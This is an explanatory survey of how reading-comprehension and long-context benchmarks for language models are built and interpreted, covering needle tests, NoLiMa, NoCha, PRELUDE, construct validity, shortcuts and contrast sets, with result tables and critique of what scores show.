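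The question repeats most of the needle's words, so the type-and-overlap rule from SQuAD would work here on a text of any length. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) add in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that the needle is easy to spot because it is unrelated to the text around it. They cite scores of 100% for GPT-4 Turbo and 98% for Command R, an open model, on texts of 128,000 tokens.

A low score on this test is informative because a model cannot use a sentence it cannot find. Even a perfect score, though, is almost no evidence that the model can follow a story, only that it can search the whole text.

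### Removing the shared words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests how much these scores depended on matching words by using needles that share almost no words with their questions. In one needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. The question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. A harder version asks about Saxony, the German state that includes Dresden.

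The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. The first column is for texts of up to 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Short texts | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 61.7 | 29.8 |

The models answered most of the questions when the text was short, so they clearly had the necessary knowledge. But they failed to find the needle in texts of 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of a typical novel. When Modarressi and colleagues restored the wording that the questions had shared with the needle, the models did much better on long texts. This is strong evidence that earlier needle scores had depended on word matching.

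Small open models still have this weakness. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens and 17.2% with 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering test, the same model fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model encodes word positions, raised the NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but accuracy still fell by about half as the text got longer. Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these figures don't reliably predict how those models would do.

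The content of the surrounding text matters as well as its length. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the passage containing the answer and added others. Passages that a search program picked for the question lowered the NoLiMa score more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew as more were added. Jia and Liang had found the same weakness in SQuAD systems.

NoLiMa items are deep in that they require outside knowledge, but they are still local, because they need only one sentence of the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version that goes a little further. The model must cite the sentence that supports its answer, in texts of up to a million characters. Some items also have a second needle that conflicts with common knowledge, so a model that relies on its memory should answer differently from one that relies on the text.

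### How much of the text an item needs

A test can be hard because the evidence is hard to find or because there is a lot of it. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, call these two properties *dispersion* and *scope*, and illustrate them with questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City:

- The city's population is easy to find and takes up a few words, so the question has low dispersion and small scope.
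- The number of syllables in the article depends on every word of it, so the scope is large, but there is nothing to search for and dispersion is low.
- Whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy depends on at least two separate parts of the article, which raises the dispersion.
- What makes the city prominent in the world depends on many facts mixed in with irrelevant ones, so both are high.

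Neither dispersion nor scope is the same as global comprehension. Scattering the evidence raises dispersion, but so does obscuring a single sentence, as NoLiMa does to make its test harder. The syllable question has large scope, but a model can answer it without understanding anything in the article. High dispersion combined with large scope is closer to what people mean by following a whole text, and Goldman and colleagues found that few benchmarks had both.

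They concede that they placed benchmarks on this scale by subjective judgement. For example, they list NarrativeQA among the benchmarks whose answers are relatively easy to find, whereas Sang and colleagues' survey had classed it as global.

An experiment in *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on this disagreement. For about 100 questions from each of several benchmarks, the researchers searched the source text for the 20 passages that best matched the question and its correct answer. They then tested GPT-4o with all 20 passages, with only the passage the model selected as most useful, and with no text.

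| Benchmark | Guessing | No text | One passage | Twenty passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench, multiple choice | 25.0 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 32.9 | 35.9 |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 73.3 |

The novels in ∞Bench average over 200,000 tokens, but scores were as high with one passage as with twenty. Scores on NarrativeQA were also nearly as high with one passage, but this is weak evidence that most of its questions are local. GPT-4o did equally well with no text, so it may have relied on its memory of the stories more than on the passages. There is better evidence that DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, requires several parts of a book, because scores were 18 points higher with twenty passages than with one.

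### Items labelled by how much they need

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 items in English and Chinese, based on documents of about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Language models drafted the questions and answers, and human experts checked them. Each of the 25 tasks is labelled "full" if it needs evidence from distant parts of the document, or "partial" if it mainly needs evidence from one area. For example, a full task might be to put nine shuffled parts of a story back in order, while the matching partial task is to reorder a single paragraph.

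Every model in the comparison scored lower on the full tasks than on the partial ones, by between 7.3 and 10.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 73.4 out of 100. The benchmark has 840 full items and 660 partial ones, so a gap in that range would put Gemini at about 69 or 70 on the full items and 78 or 79 on the partial ones.

Document length affected Gemini's score less than how much of the document the task required. Gemini scored 74.5 on the shortest documents and 71.8 on the longest, which were 32 times as long. A benchmark could therefore use much longer texts without becoming much harder for such a model.

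The gap between full and partial tasks is weaker evidence about comprehension, because the labels describe where the relevant information is in the text, not what a model must do with it. The full tasks include ranking common words by frequency and listing every spelling mistake, which require processing a lot of text but little understanding of it.

In *Context Is Not Comprehension*, Pan and Williams (2025) controlled the difficulty more closely by hiding arithmetic in stories. In one example, an engineer called Anya receives one crate of cells and later two more, and labels the total "Daily Cell Intake". The total, three, never appears in the story. A later step takes the larger of Daily Cell Intake and four, so the model has to work out the total and carry it forward. Full test items have up to eight such operations, spread over about 10,000 tokens of story.

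Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100% of the problems when they were written as plain arithmetic, but 55.3% when they were told as stories. DeepSeek V3's score fell from 93.7% to 25.1%. A model cannot answer these items by finding one sentence or remembering a book. But models were not allowed to write out their reasoning in the answer, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. Language models also wrote and checked the stories, so faulty items could account for some of the drop.

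### True and false claims about new novels

Karpinska and colleagues wanted to test models on real novels that were not in their training data. Their benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. For each pair, someone who had read the book wrote a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. The model is given the whole book, 127,000 tokens on average, and judges one claim at a time. A pair counts as correct only if the model judges both claims correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

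An item about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup* shows why the claims were scored in pairs. In the true claim, a character called Nusis cannot work out what a key from Rona's wooden chest opens. One model rejected this claim, and its explanation was that the key had not come from the chest. When it judged the false claim, it did not dispute the same detail. If each claim were scored separately, the model could get half credit for this pair despite contradicting itself about the book.

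The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right. GPT-4 Turbo, which had a perfect needle score, got 40.2%, and Command R got 19.6%, which is below chance. Other readers of the same books judged 152 of the claims and agreed with the official answers on 148 (97.4%).

These figures overstate the gap between people and GPT-4o because the human score is for single claims and the model's is for pairs. GPT-4o was correct on about 77% of single claims, roughly 20 points below people rather than 40.

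For 121 of the pairs, annotators also marked how much of the book each pair needed. Karpinska and colleagues report the average for six commercial models given the whole book, and for GPT-4o given excerpts of about 285 words each, found by keyword search.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
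| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

Given five excerpts, GPT-4o did no better than guessing, except on pairs that could be decided from a sentence or two. This is good evidence that most NoCha pairs are hard to solve with a simple search, which NarrativeQA and QuALITY had not shown so directly. The result in the first row is less certain than the others because it covers only 15 pairs.

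On the pairs that all the commercial models had attempted, GPT-4o scored nearly as well with fifty excerpts (51.0%) as with the whole book (58.2%), though together the excerpts made up about 17% of a book on average. Either the excerpts usually held the important evidence, or GPT-4o made poor use of the remaining 83%.

Extra text also appeared to interfere with reading. Four of the books are collections of short stories, so Karpinska and colleagues could test a model on the same claims with either the relevant story or the entire collection. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the entire collection. Judging the claims required nothing from the other stories, so difficulty connecting distant events does not explain the drop.

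Some correct answers also came with wrong explanations. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read. Among correctly judged claims, the share of explanations with errors ranged from 17% for Claude 3 Opus to 66% for Gemini Flash 1.5. GPT-4o, for example, correctly rejected the claim that a mystery novel gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11. It cited a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon as an earlier hint, but the victim was poisoned, and the narrator mentions those two things as typical features of a mystery's opening.

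NoCha guards less well against answers from memory as its books get older and enter the training data. Its makers keep most items private but released those about four classic novels as a sample. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o judged 80.2% of single claims from this public part correctly without any text and 73.8% with twenty retrieved passages. A high score on the public part is therefore no evidence that a model read the text it was given.

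### Backstories that the book doesn't contain

PRELUDE, Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, tries to avoid this problem by using invented episodes from a character's life, set before the story begins. The model has to decide whether each episode is consistent with the novel. Even a model that has memorised the novel can't have memorised the answers, because the episodes are not in the book.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o generated the backstories for 40 characters from 13 books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Rebecca*. Four people who had read the books several times then labelled each episode, spending about ten minutes on each item. This produced 795 items. Yu and colleagues use the examples below to define the labels.

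| Label | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a single detail | 94 | Eustace, in the Narnia books, was born in London; the novel says Cambridge |
| Contradicts the wider story or its style | 267 | Faria, in *Monte Cristo*, learned about poisons from an Indian medical text; he never shows such knowledge |
| Consistent, and fills a gap | 270 | Sirius Black, in *Harry Potter*, spent time with non-magical people to annoy his parents |
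| Consistent, but a side story | 164 | Faria went to university at the age of 12 |

Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. This figure seems to include every consistent item, because it equals the share left after removing the 94 contradictions of a single detail. Counting them all is reasonable in principle, since confirming that nothing in a novel contradicts an episode means checking the whole novel. But a system can also answer "consistent" just because it has found no problem. Among the contradictions alone, 74% go beyond a single detail.

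The main score is again F1, but here it measures how well a system identifies the labels "consistent" and "contradictory". Yu and colleagues calculate it for each label and average the two. The table gives results for all 795 items, first without any of the novel's text and then with 40 excerpts chosen by a search program, about 20,000 tokens in total.

| Model | No text | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|
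| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.5 | 61.3 |

The best result came from a model working entirely from memory, and giving it part of the book lowered its score. Excerpts helped the models that had done worst without them, presumably because those models had memorized less of the novels. Most models also labeled more backstories contradictory when given excerpts, often because of small or debatable inconsistencies.

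Searching may have helped so little because the evidence can be spread across the whole novel. A program can look for passages that resemble a backstory, but no passage says that Faria knows nothing about poisons. A reader infers this from everything he does and says. Adding more excerpts did not solve the problem, since GPT-4o did best with about 20,000 tokens and worse with longer selections.

### What the human comparison measures

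Three people who knew the books and had not helped label the benchmark judged 100 of the items, with an F1 of 81.7. The best system on those items, DeepSeek-R1 given no text, scored 65.0. Yu and colleagues also checked by hand whether some of the systems had given valid reasons. They used each system's most accurate run, whereas most of the answer accuracies below are averages over three runs.

| | Correct answer | Correct answer with a valid reason |
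|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no text | 69% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no text | 65% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, excerpts | 66% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, excerpts | 66% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B, excerpts | 64% | 45% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, web search | 63% | 51% |

The second column is the better measure, because guessing between two possible answers is right half the time. A system that had a valid reason for 43% of the items and guessed the rest at random would answer about 71% correctly, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Guessing is therefore enough to explain the correct answers given for wrong reasons, but scoring only the answers made the models look much closer to people than they were.

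Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, gave the most valid reasons of the systems checked, but its answers were the least accurate. Yu and colleagues conclude that existing commentary on the novels is not enough to solve the task. This fits the task's design, since a language model invented the episodes and existing commentary would rarely cover them.

The human accuracy of 82% is uncertain because it comes from only 100 items, which gives a 95% interval of about 73% to 88%. The people who labelled the benchmark also disagreed on some items even after training, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One disputed backstory would make a monk in a martial-arts novel about 120 years old. The novel has healthy fighters over 100, so whether 120 is too old is a matter of opinion. Some answers marked wrong on such items, whether from people or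 models, may be defensible readings.

PRELUDE seems free of the flaw in the Story Cloze Test, where the wording of the endings gave away the answer. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 695 labelled backstories without any text from the books, and it scored 52.4 on the remaining 100, slightly below its 53.8 before training. If the backstories' wording had strongly revealed the labels, training would probably have raised the score. Yu and colleagues take the result as a sign that language models lack the necessary kind of reasoning, but training on so few examples can't establish that.

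The evidence that PRELUDE requires several passages is less convincing. GPT-4o scored 53.0% with the single best passage and 59.0% with twenty, where guessing would score 50%. With about 100 items, a six-point difference could easily be chance, and scores this close to guessing are weak evidence about what the task requires.

A more serious problem for a long-context benchmark is that Yu and colleagues gave no system a full book. The models worked from memory, excerpts or the web, while the people had read the novels and knew them well. The gap of about 17 F1 points therefore reflects differences in both ability and the information available to each group. Gemini 2.5 Pro could accept a million tokens, so at least the shorter novels would have fitted.

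These models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. We can't infer from their scores whether a leading model of late 2026, given the full text of *Rebecca*, would judge Mrs Danvers's past as well as someone who had read the novel.

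## What a benchmark score can show about understanding

A system that scores 90% on a reading benchmark has matched the answer key on 90% of the items. We need several more premises to conclude that the system understands what it reads, and different kinds of evidence count against different premises.

| Premise | Evidence that attacks it |
|---|---|
| 1. The score is accurate. | Mistakes in the answer key, as in HellaSwag, or too few items to rule out luck |
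| 2. The system got its answers from the passage. | High scores without the passage, and models that have memorised the book |
| 3. It used the skill that the test makers had in mind. | Wrong answers copied from an added sentence that resembles the question |
| 4. The items cover what it takes to understand such a passage. | Counts of what items need, such as the 2 in 100 CNN items that needed several sentences |
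| 5. The system would do as well on other texts and other questions. | Scores that fall after a small change, as BiDAF's did when the distractor moved to the start of the paragraph |

If all five hold, the score is good evidence that the system understands texts of this kind. If one fails, the score is weaker evidence, but the system may still understand them, just as a model that has memorised a novel may also be able to read it.

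### Shortcuts in items and in systems

Critics of benchmarks make three claims that are easy to confuse: that an item permits a shortcut, that a particular system uses it, and that the system lacks the skill being tested. The HotpotQA question about the headquarters of Sachin Warrier's former employer shows how they differ. The item permits a shortcut because its paragraphs mention only one headquarters. When Jiang and Bansal added others, a network copied wrong answers from them, which is evidence that it used the shortcut. These errors don't show that the network couldn't connect two facts, because looking for a headquarters had usually been enough in training.

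Showing that a system lacks a skill takes more. The tester needs items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer and nothing else, such as the vocabulary or format, is unusually hard. The system must also have had a fair chance to learn the skill.

A benchmark can permit a shortcut that models don't use. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, tried several versions of the type-and-overlap rule on Quoref, a benchmark whose questions require working out whom or what an expression refers to. The best version of the rule scored 21.5% F1, while the weakest of five neural networks scored 50.9% and the strongest 82.1%. The rule can't explain most of the networks' right answers, though they may have used better shortcuts.

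### The case for defining comprehension first

Most of the fixes in earlier sections make items harder, by filtering out easy ones or adding distractors. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, think difficulty is the wrong aim. They compare pursuing it to training as a sprinter by doing whichever gym exercises look hard. Some will help, but nobody has checked that together they cover what a sprinter needs.

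Dunietz and colleagues propose first deciding what a reader should know after reading a certain kind of text. For stories, they take four subjects from research on human readers: where things are, what happens when, how one event causes another, and why characters act as they do. Test makers then write questions on each subject for every story. Dunietz and colleagues call these four subjects a minimum because they leave out, among other things, a story's message.

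One of their examples is a fragment in which a dog called Rover goes out into the rain and comes straight back. If a program deletes every fifth word, as in a mechanical cloze test, the reader sees:

"One day, it was ___. When Allie arrived, Rover ___ out the door. He ___ when he felt the ___. He ran right back ___."

The missing words are "raining", "ran", "barked", "rain" and "inside". Because "raining" and "rain" are both missing, "snowing" and "snow" would fit just as well. A reader can copy "ran" from the last sentence, while nothing in the text favours "barked" over "shivered". "Inside" is a better item because the reader has to notice that Rover had gone out.

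Space, time, cause and motive lead to different questions. Dunietz and colleagues' notes on this fragment cover all of these except cause, and the question about cause below follows the same pattern.

| Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Where is Rover after he runs out the door? | In the yard |
| Time | Is it still raining at the end? | Yes |
| Cause | How does Rover come to feel the rain? | He leaves the house while it is raining, and rain falls on things that are outside |
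| Motive | Why does Rover run inside rather than stay where he is? | He would be dry there, and most dogs prefer not to get rained on |

The fragment never mentions a yard, and never states that the rain continues or that Rover dislikes it. A cloze test can't test these points directly, because it can only delete words that are in the text. People also seldom ask about them, because the answers seem obvious. Dunietz and colleagues see this as a general weakness of questions written by crowd workers and examiners.

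Researchers wrote 201 new questions about two stories from RACE, a benchmark of exam questions. They sorted the new questions into 98 groups, and the questions in each group asked for the same information in different words. The language model XLNet scored about 82% on RACE's own questions but 37% on the new questions, where guessing would score 15%. Two people averaged 96% on the new questions.

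The size of that drop is hard to interpret. The writers deliberately filled the wrong options with words from the passage and offered about five options instead of RACE's four, so the new questions would have been harder even on the same subjects. Two stories are also a very small sample. The experiment is good evidence that a high RACE score did not guarantee knowledge of basic facts about a RACE story, but weaker evidence that the choice of subjects caused the drop.

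Dunietz and colleagues also counted a group of wordings as correct only if every answer in it was correct. XLNet's score then fell from 37% to 20%, and people's from 96% to 93%. The researchers take XLNet's larger fall as a sign of brittleness, but most of the difference follows from its lower starting score. If the answers to two wordings were independent, a starting score of 37% would fall to about 14%, and one of 96% to about 92%.

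A list of subjects mainly supports the fourth premise, that the items cover what understanding requires. It doesn't prevent shortcuts. Given a few options, a system could pick the right reason Rover went inside using only general facts about dogs and rain.

### Beyond who did what to whom

In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) start from the more general standard that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They consider this sufficient but not necessary, since there are other ways to show understanding.

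No benchmark can include every possible question, so its makers have to choose. Gardner and colleagues observe that most existing questions test *local predicate-argument structure*, meaning who did what to whom within a sentence. A SQuAD worker who replaces a noun phrase with "who" or "what" produces this kind of question. Gardner and colleagues would add questions about how sentences fit together, an author's purpose, and what follows from the text. For example, someone who reads that Bill loves Mary and that Mary has cancer should be able to infer that Bill will be sad.

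The standard must also limit what counts as a question about the text. Gardner and colleagues would exclude a question that asks for a country's population when the passage only names the country. A reader could understand the passage perfectly and not know the figure.

Gardner and colleagues disagree with Dunietz and colleagues about how much difficulty matters, and both have a point because their main concerns differ. Gardner and colleagues are mainly worried about how systems get their answers, so they list complex reasoning, such as combining several facts, among the ways to block shortcuts. Dunietz and colleagues, who are mainly worried about which answers are worth having, reply in effect that what matters is whether a reader knows a fact, however many steps it took to infer.

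### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the ability it is named after. In their paper on benchmark design, Sugawara and colleagues apply six aspects of construct validity to machine reading.

| Part | What it requires of a reading benchmark |
|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover the range of reading skills |
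| Substantive | Right answers come from the intended steps |
| Structural | The scores reflect those steps and not only the final answer |
| Generalizability | Scores are reliable and findings carry over to other benchmarks |
| External | Scores relate as expected to scores on other language tasks |
| Consequential | The system is robust and fair enough for its intended use |

They consider the substantive part the most important and suggest two ways to improve it. The first is to write shortcut-proof questions. To check a question, a tester can remove the feature it is supposed to depend on and see whether people can still answer. If they can still answer when every pronoun is replaced with a dummy word, the question doesn't test pronouns.

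Filtering out items that a simple model can solve is less reliable, because the filter doesn't distinguish quirks of the benchmark from knowledge of the world. The model might learn that wrong endings often mention pizza, which is a quirk, or that dogs dislike rain, which is common sense, and either pattern can help it predict the answer. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that test makers must decide, before filtering, which knowledge they want to test. To test reading without prior knowledge, they could use fictional situations in which the usual patterns don't hold.

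The second suggestion is to make explanation part of the task. Before saying where the princess in the example story wandered, a system would have to say who escaped and from where. A system that only looked for a place name would probably fail these earlier questions. This is a more direct check than a general explanation, which may be correct without describing how the system got its answer.

A good reading question may not test the skill it was written to test. In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, Ma, Flor and Wang (2025) asked GPT-4o to write school reading questions that required a specified kind of inference, such as linking two sentences through a pronoun. Human reviewers judged 93.8% of the questions good enough to use, but only 42.6% required the kind of inference requested. Two researchers independently gave the same label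 to 86% of 192 existing questions, so the categories were clear enough for people to apply.

### How often benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, covering reading, reasoning, coding and many other subjects. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, though the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

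These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment, and most papers had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 53% figure also favors the benchmarks, because it counts any paper that argues for its benchmark's validity, however weakly.

Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any secondary skill a task requires. Their main example is GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems whose makers attributed its difficulty to both reading and reasoning. A wrong answer could therefore come from misreading the problem or from bad reasoning. Similarly, when a question in a reading benchmark also needs arithmetic or outside knowledge, a low score may underestimate how well a system reads.

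### Agreement between benchmarks

A test can be useful without resembling what it measures. Taylor's cloze test, for example, was a useful measure of readability. If methods rank in the same order on crude cloze items as on careful human-written questions, the flaws in the cloze items may matter less than critics think.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, tested this with 32 benchmarks and 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020. An approach is a design and a training method, as opposed to one trained system. They trained each approach afresh on each benchmark and compared the resulting rankings, partly with Kendall's τ:

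τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Twenty approaches make 190 pairs. If two benchmarks put about 176 of those pairs in the same order and the other 14 in opposite orders, Kendall's τ is about 0.85. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 0.8 as high.

| Compared with SQuAD | τ |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA (written by people) | 0.92 |
| NewsQA (written by people) | 0.87 |
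| DROP (written by people) | 0.77 |
| Children's Book Test, names and common nouns (cloze) | 0.85 and 0.88 |
| LAMBADA (cloze) | 0.85 |
| CNN (cloze) | 0.82 |

The approaches ranked in about the same order on the cloze tests as on SQuAD, and the match was roughly as close as it was for the human-written benchmarks. This is strong evidence that researchers who spent years improving SQuAD scores were not just learning tricks specific to SQuAD. It also supports using cheap, automatically generated items to choose between designs.

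A high τ between two benchmarks is weaker evidence of understanding. Liu and colleagues retrained the approaches for every benchmark, so a high τ doesn't mean that a system trained on one will do well on another. They note that systems trained only on SQuAD do badly elsewhere. Two benchmarks can also agree because the same shortcut works on both.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence for the second possibility. They generated passages of 150 random words and made cloze questions by taking the words around a blank, replacing some with related words, deleting others and changing the order. The passages have no meaning, so a system can answer only by finding the words that roughly match the question. The older approaches ranked in much the same order on this test as on SQuAD. Their SQuAD ranking is therefore what we would expect if SQuAD measured only their skill at approximate matching.

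For systems first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, such as BERT, results on the nonsense test and SQuAD did not agree. That earlier training therefore added more than the kind of matching the nonsense test requires, which supports the defenders. But results on another artificial benchmark agreed with SQuAD for systems both with and without that training. Its passages were lists of database facts, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", with varied names for the same things. A system had to know that "birthplace" and "born in" are equivalent, or that an employer has employees, but it didn't have to follow a story or argument.

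Agreement between benchmarks can also be too high. *Construct validity* requires that a test's results differ from those of tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses this property, called discriminant validity. HotpotQA was designed to test whether systems can combine passages, while most SQuAD questions need only one sentence, yet the two had a τ of 0.92. We can't tell from this correlation alone whether approaches that read single sentences well also combine passages well, or whether HotpotQA largely tests the same local skill as SQuAD. The second explanation would fit the success of systems that read one HotpotQA paragraph at a time.

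### When one word depends on the whole plot

Defenders can also argue that filling in a blank has no built-in limit on difficulty, and that restoring one word can require understanding a whole text. Suppose a detective novel ends with "The murderer was ___". To fill the blank for the right reasons, a reader has to connect alibis, motives and clues from the whole book.

This shows that cloze items need not be local. It doesn't show that any existing benchmark contains many items like this one, and LAMBADA's passages, at 75 tokens, are far too short for a plot. Even when the blank is hard, a system might get the name right without working it out from the plot, by picking a frequently mentioned suspect or remembering the book. In a test that deleted each word of the novel in turn, the murderer's name would be one item among perhaps 100,000, so getting it wrong would hardly change the score.

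### Shallow reading in people

People take shortcuts too. In the Moses illusion, many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists use the term *good-enough processing* for reading that produces an interpretation adequate for the moment without working out every detail. Ray Choudhury and colleagues mention that people also skim deliberately to save effort, and that superficial cues can mislead capable students.

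One shallow answer doesn't show that a reader can't read carefully, whether the reader is a person falling for the Moses illusion or a language model making a similar mistake. But it isn't evidence of understanding either. We credit people with careful reading because of what they do elsewhere, such as correcting themselves when someone points out the name, and we need similar evidence before crediting a model. People's shortcuts may also work differently from a model's. Jia and Liang's added sentences, for example, misled systems far more often than people.

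*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a test that works for people may not work for models. An exam can test people with only a few questions because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake.

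To put this formally, let *f* be an interpretation of a concept, which classifies every example as valid or not, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*,

and no smaller part of *S* would do. A person who passes must then have the right interpretation. If models can misunderstand in ways outside *F*ₕ, a model might pass and still be wrong about other examples.

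Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and about as often when asked to edit one. The paper reports a 55% failure rate for recognising examples, but on a scale where random guessing would score 100%, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time.

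These results concern concepts rather than passages, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The argument also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it. This is more plausible for a haiku than for a game theory concept, whose definition a student may have memorized. Still, the argument gives a good reason not to interpret a model's score on a school reading exam as we would a pupil's.

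### Small edits that change the answer

Accuracy on separate items can't show whether a system would change its answer when an edit to an item changes the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) therefore took items from ten existing benchmarks and had experts make small edits, most of which changed the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. A system is *consistent* on the set only if it answers every version correctly.

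Many questions in DROP, a benchmark about numbers and events in a paragraph, ask which of two events in a war happened first. The paragraph usually describes events in chronological order, so a system that always picks the event mentioned first will do well on these questions. An expert can expose this shortcut by swapping the two dates. The correct answer changes but the order of mention doesn't, so the system gets the new version wrong.

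The table gives results for some of the best models of the time on four reading benchmarks. The first two columns report F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES, and accuracy for BoolQ. ROPES asks readers to apply a described cause and effect to a new situation.

| Benchmark | Original items | Edited items | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
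| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |

Some edits may have made the items harder for anyone. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 95.2 on original Quoref items and 88.4 on edited ones, so greater difficulty could explain a good part of the model's 15-point drop there. On ROPES, people lost only 3 points, while the model lost 15. Some DROP edits added steps of reasoning, but the model scored higher on those (67.5) than on edits that reordered events (47.3), so the extra steps were not its main problem.

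Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure shows that a system doesn't follow the distinction being tested, but a system that succeeds on a few edits may still fail on others.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues credit a system with a skill only if it answers correctly, relies on information a competent reader would find relevant, and keeps doing both when the text or question changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. They tested this with comparison questions, such as which of two films came out earlier. RoBERTa, the strongest network they tested, scored 99.4%. It still scored 98.9% when "later" replaced "earlier", so it seemed to be using the right word. But when the replacement was a comparison word that had not occurred in its training questions, the score fell to 77.2%. This is well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, but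 a person who understands "younger" can usually also handle "more junior".

Training on edited items can make this kind of test useless. In *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) changed "She scored a goal" to "She almost scored a goal" in football reports, so that the goal no longer counted. After the edit, a model trained on SQuAD got only 11% of the items it had previously answered correctly. Adding 1,000 edited examples to its training raised this to 92%.

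They then moved "almost" so that the player scored "from almost 25 metres away", which makes the goal count again. A model trained on a mixture of original and edited examples answered only 0.03% of these items correctly, because it had learned to skip any sentence containing a word like "almost". Without this last test, its earlier success would have looked like an understanding of the word.

### Checking reasons and setting cues against each other

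If a model gives a reason for its answer, a tester can check whether the reason is valid. Yu and colleagues did this for PRELUDE and found that many correct answers had invalid reasons. But even a valid reason may not be the one that produced the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a test for this, in which researchers change only one piece of information in a question and compare what changes the model's answer with what the model says influenced it.

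A model might answer that Rover went inside because of the rain. The tester could change the rain to fierce heat throughout the story and ask again. If the answer still mentions rain, the reason didn't come from the text. If it mentions heat, the model has at least used the weather in the story, though the answer may still depend on a general assumption about dogs.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model classify a text, make the smallest change that should reverse its answer, and classify the changed text. If the answer stays the same, the model's account of what mattered was wrong. A reversal is weaker evidence that the account was right, because a model can rewrite so much of a text that almost any method of classifying it would give a new answer.

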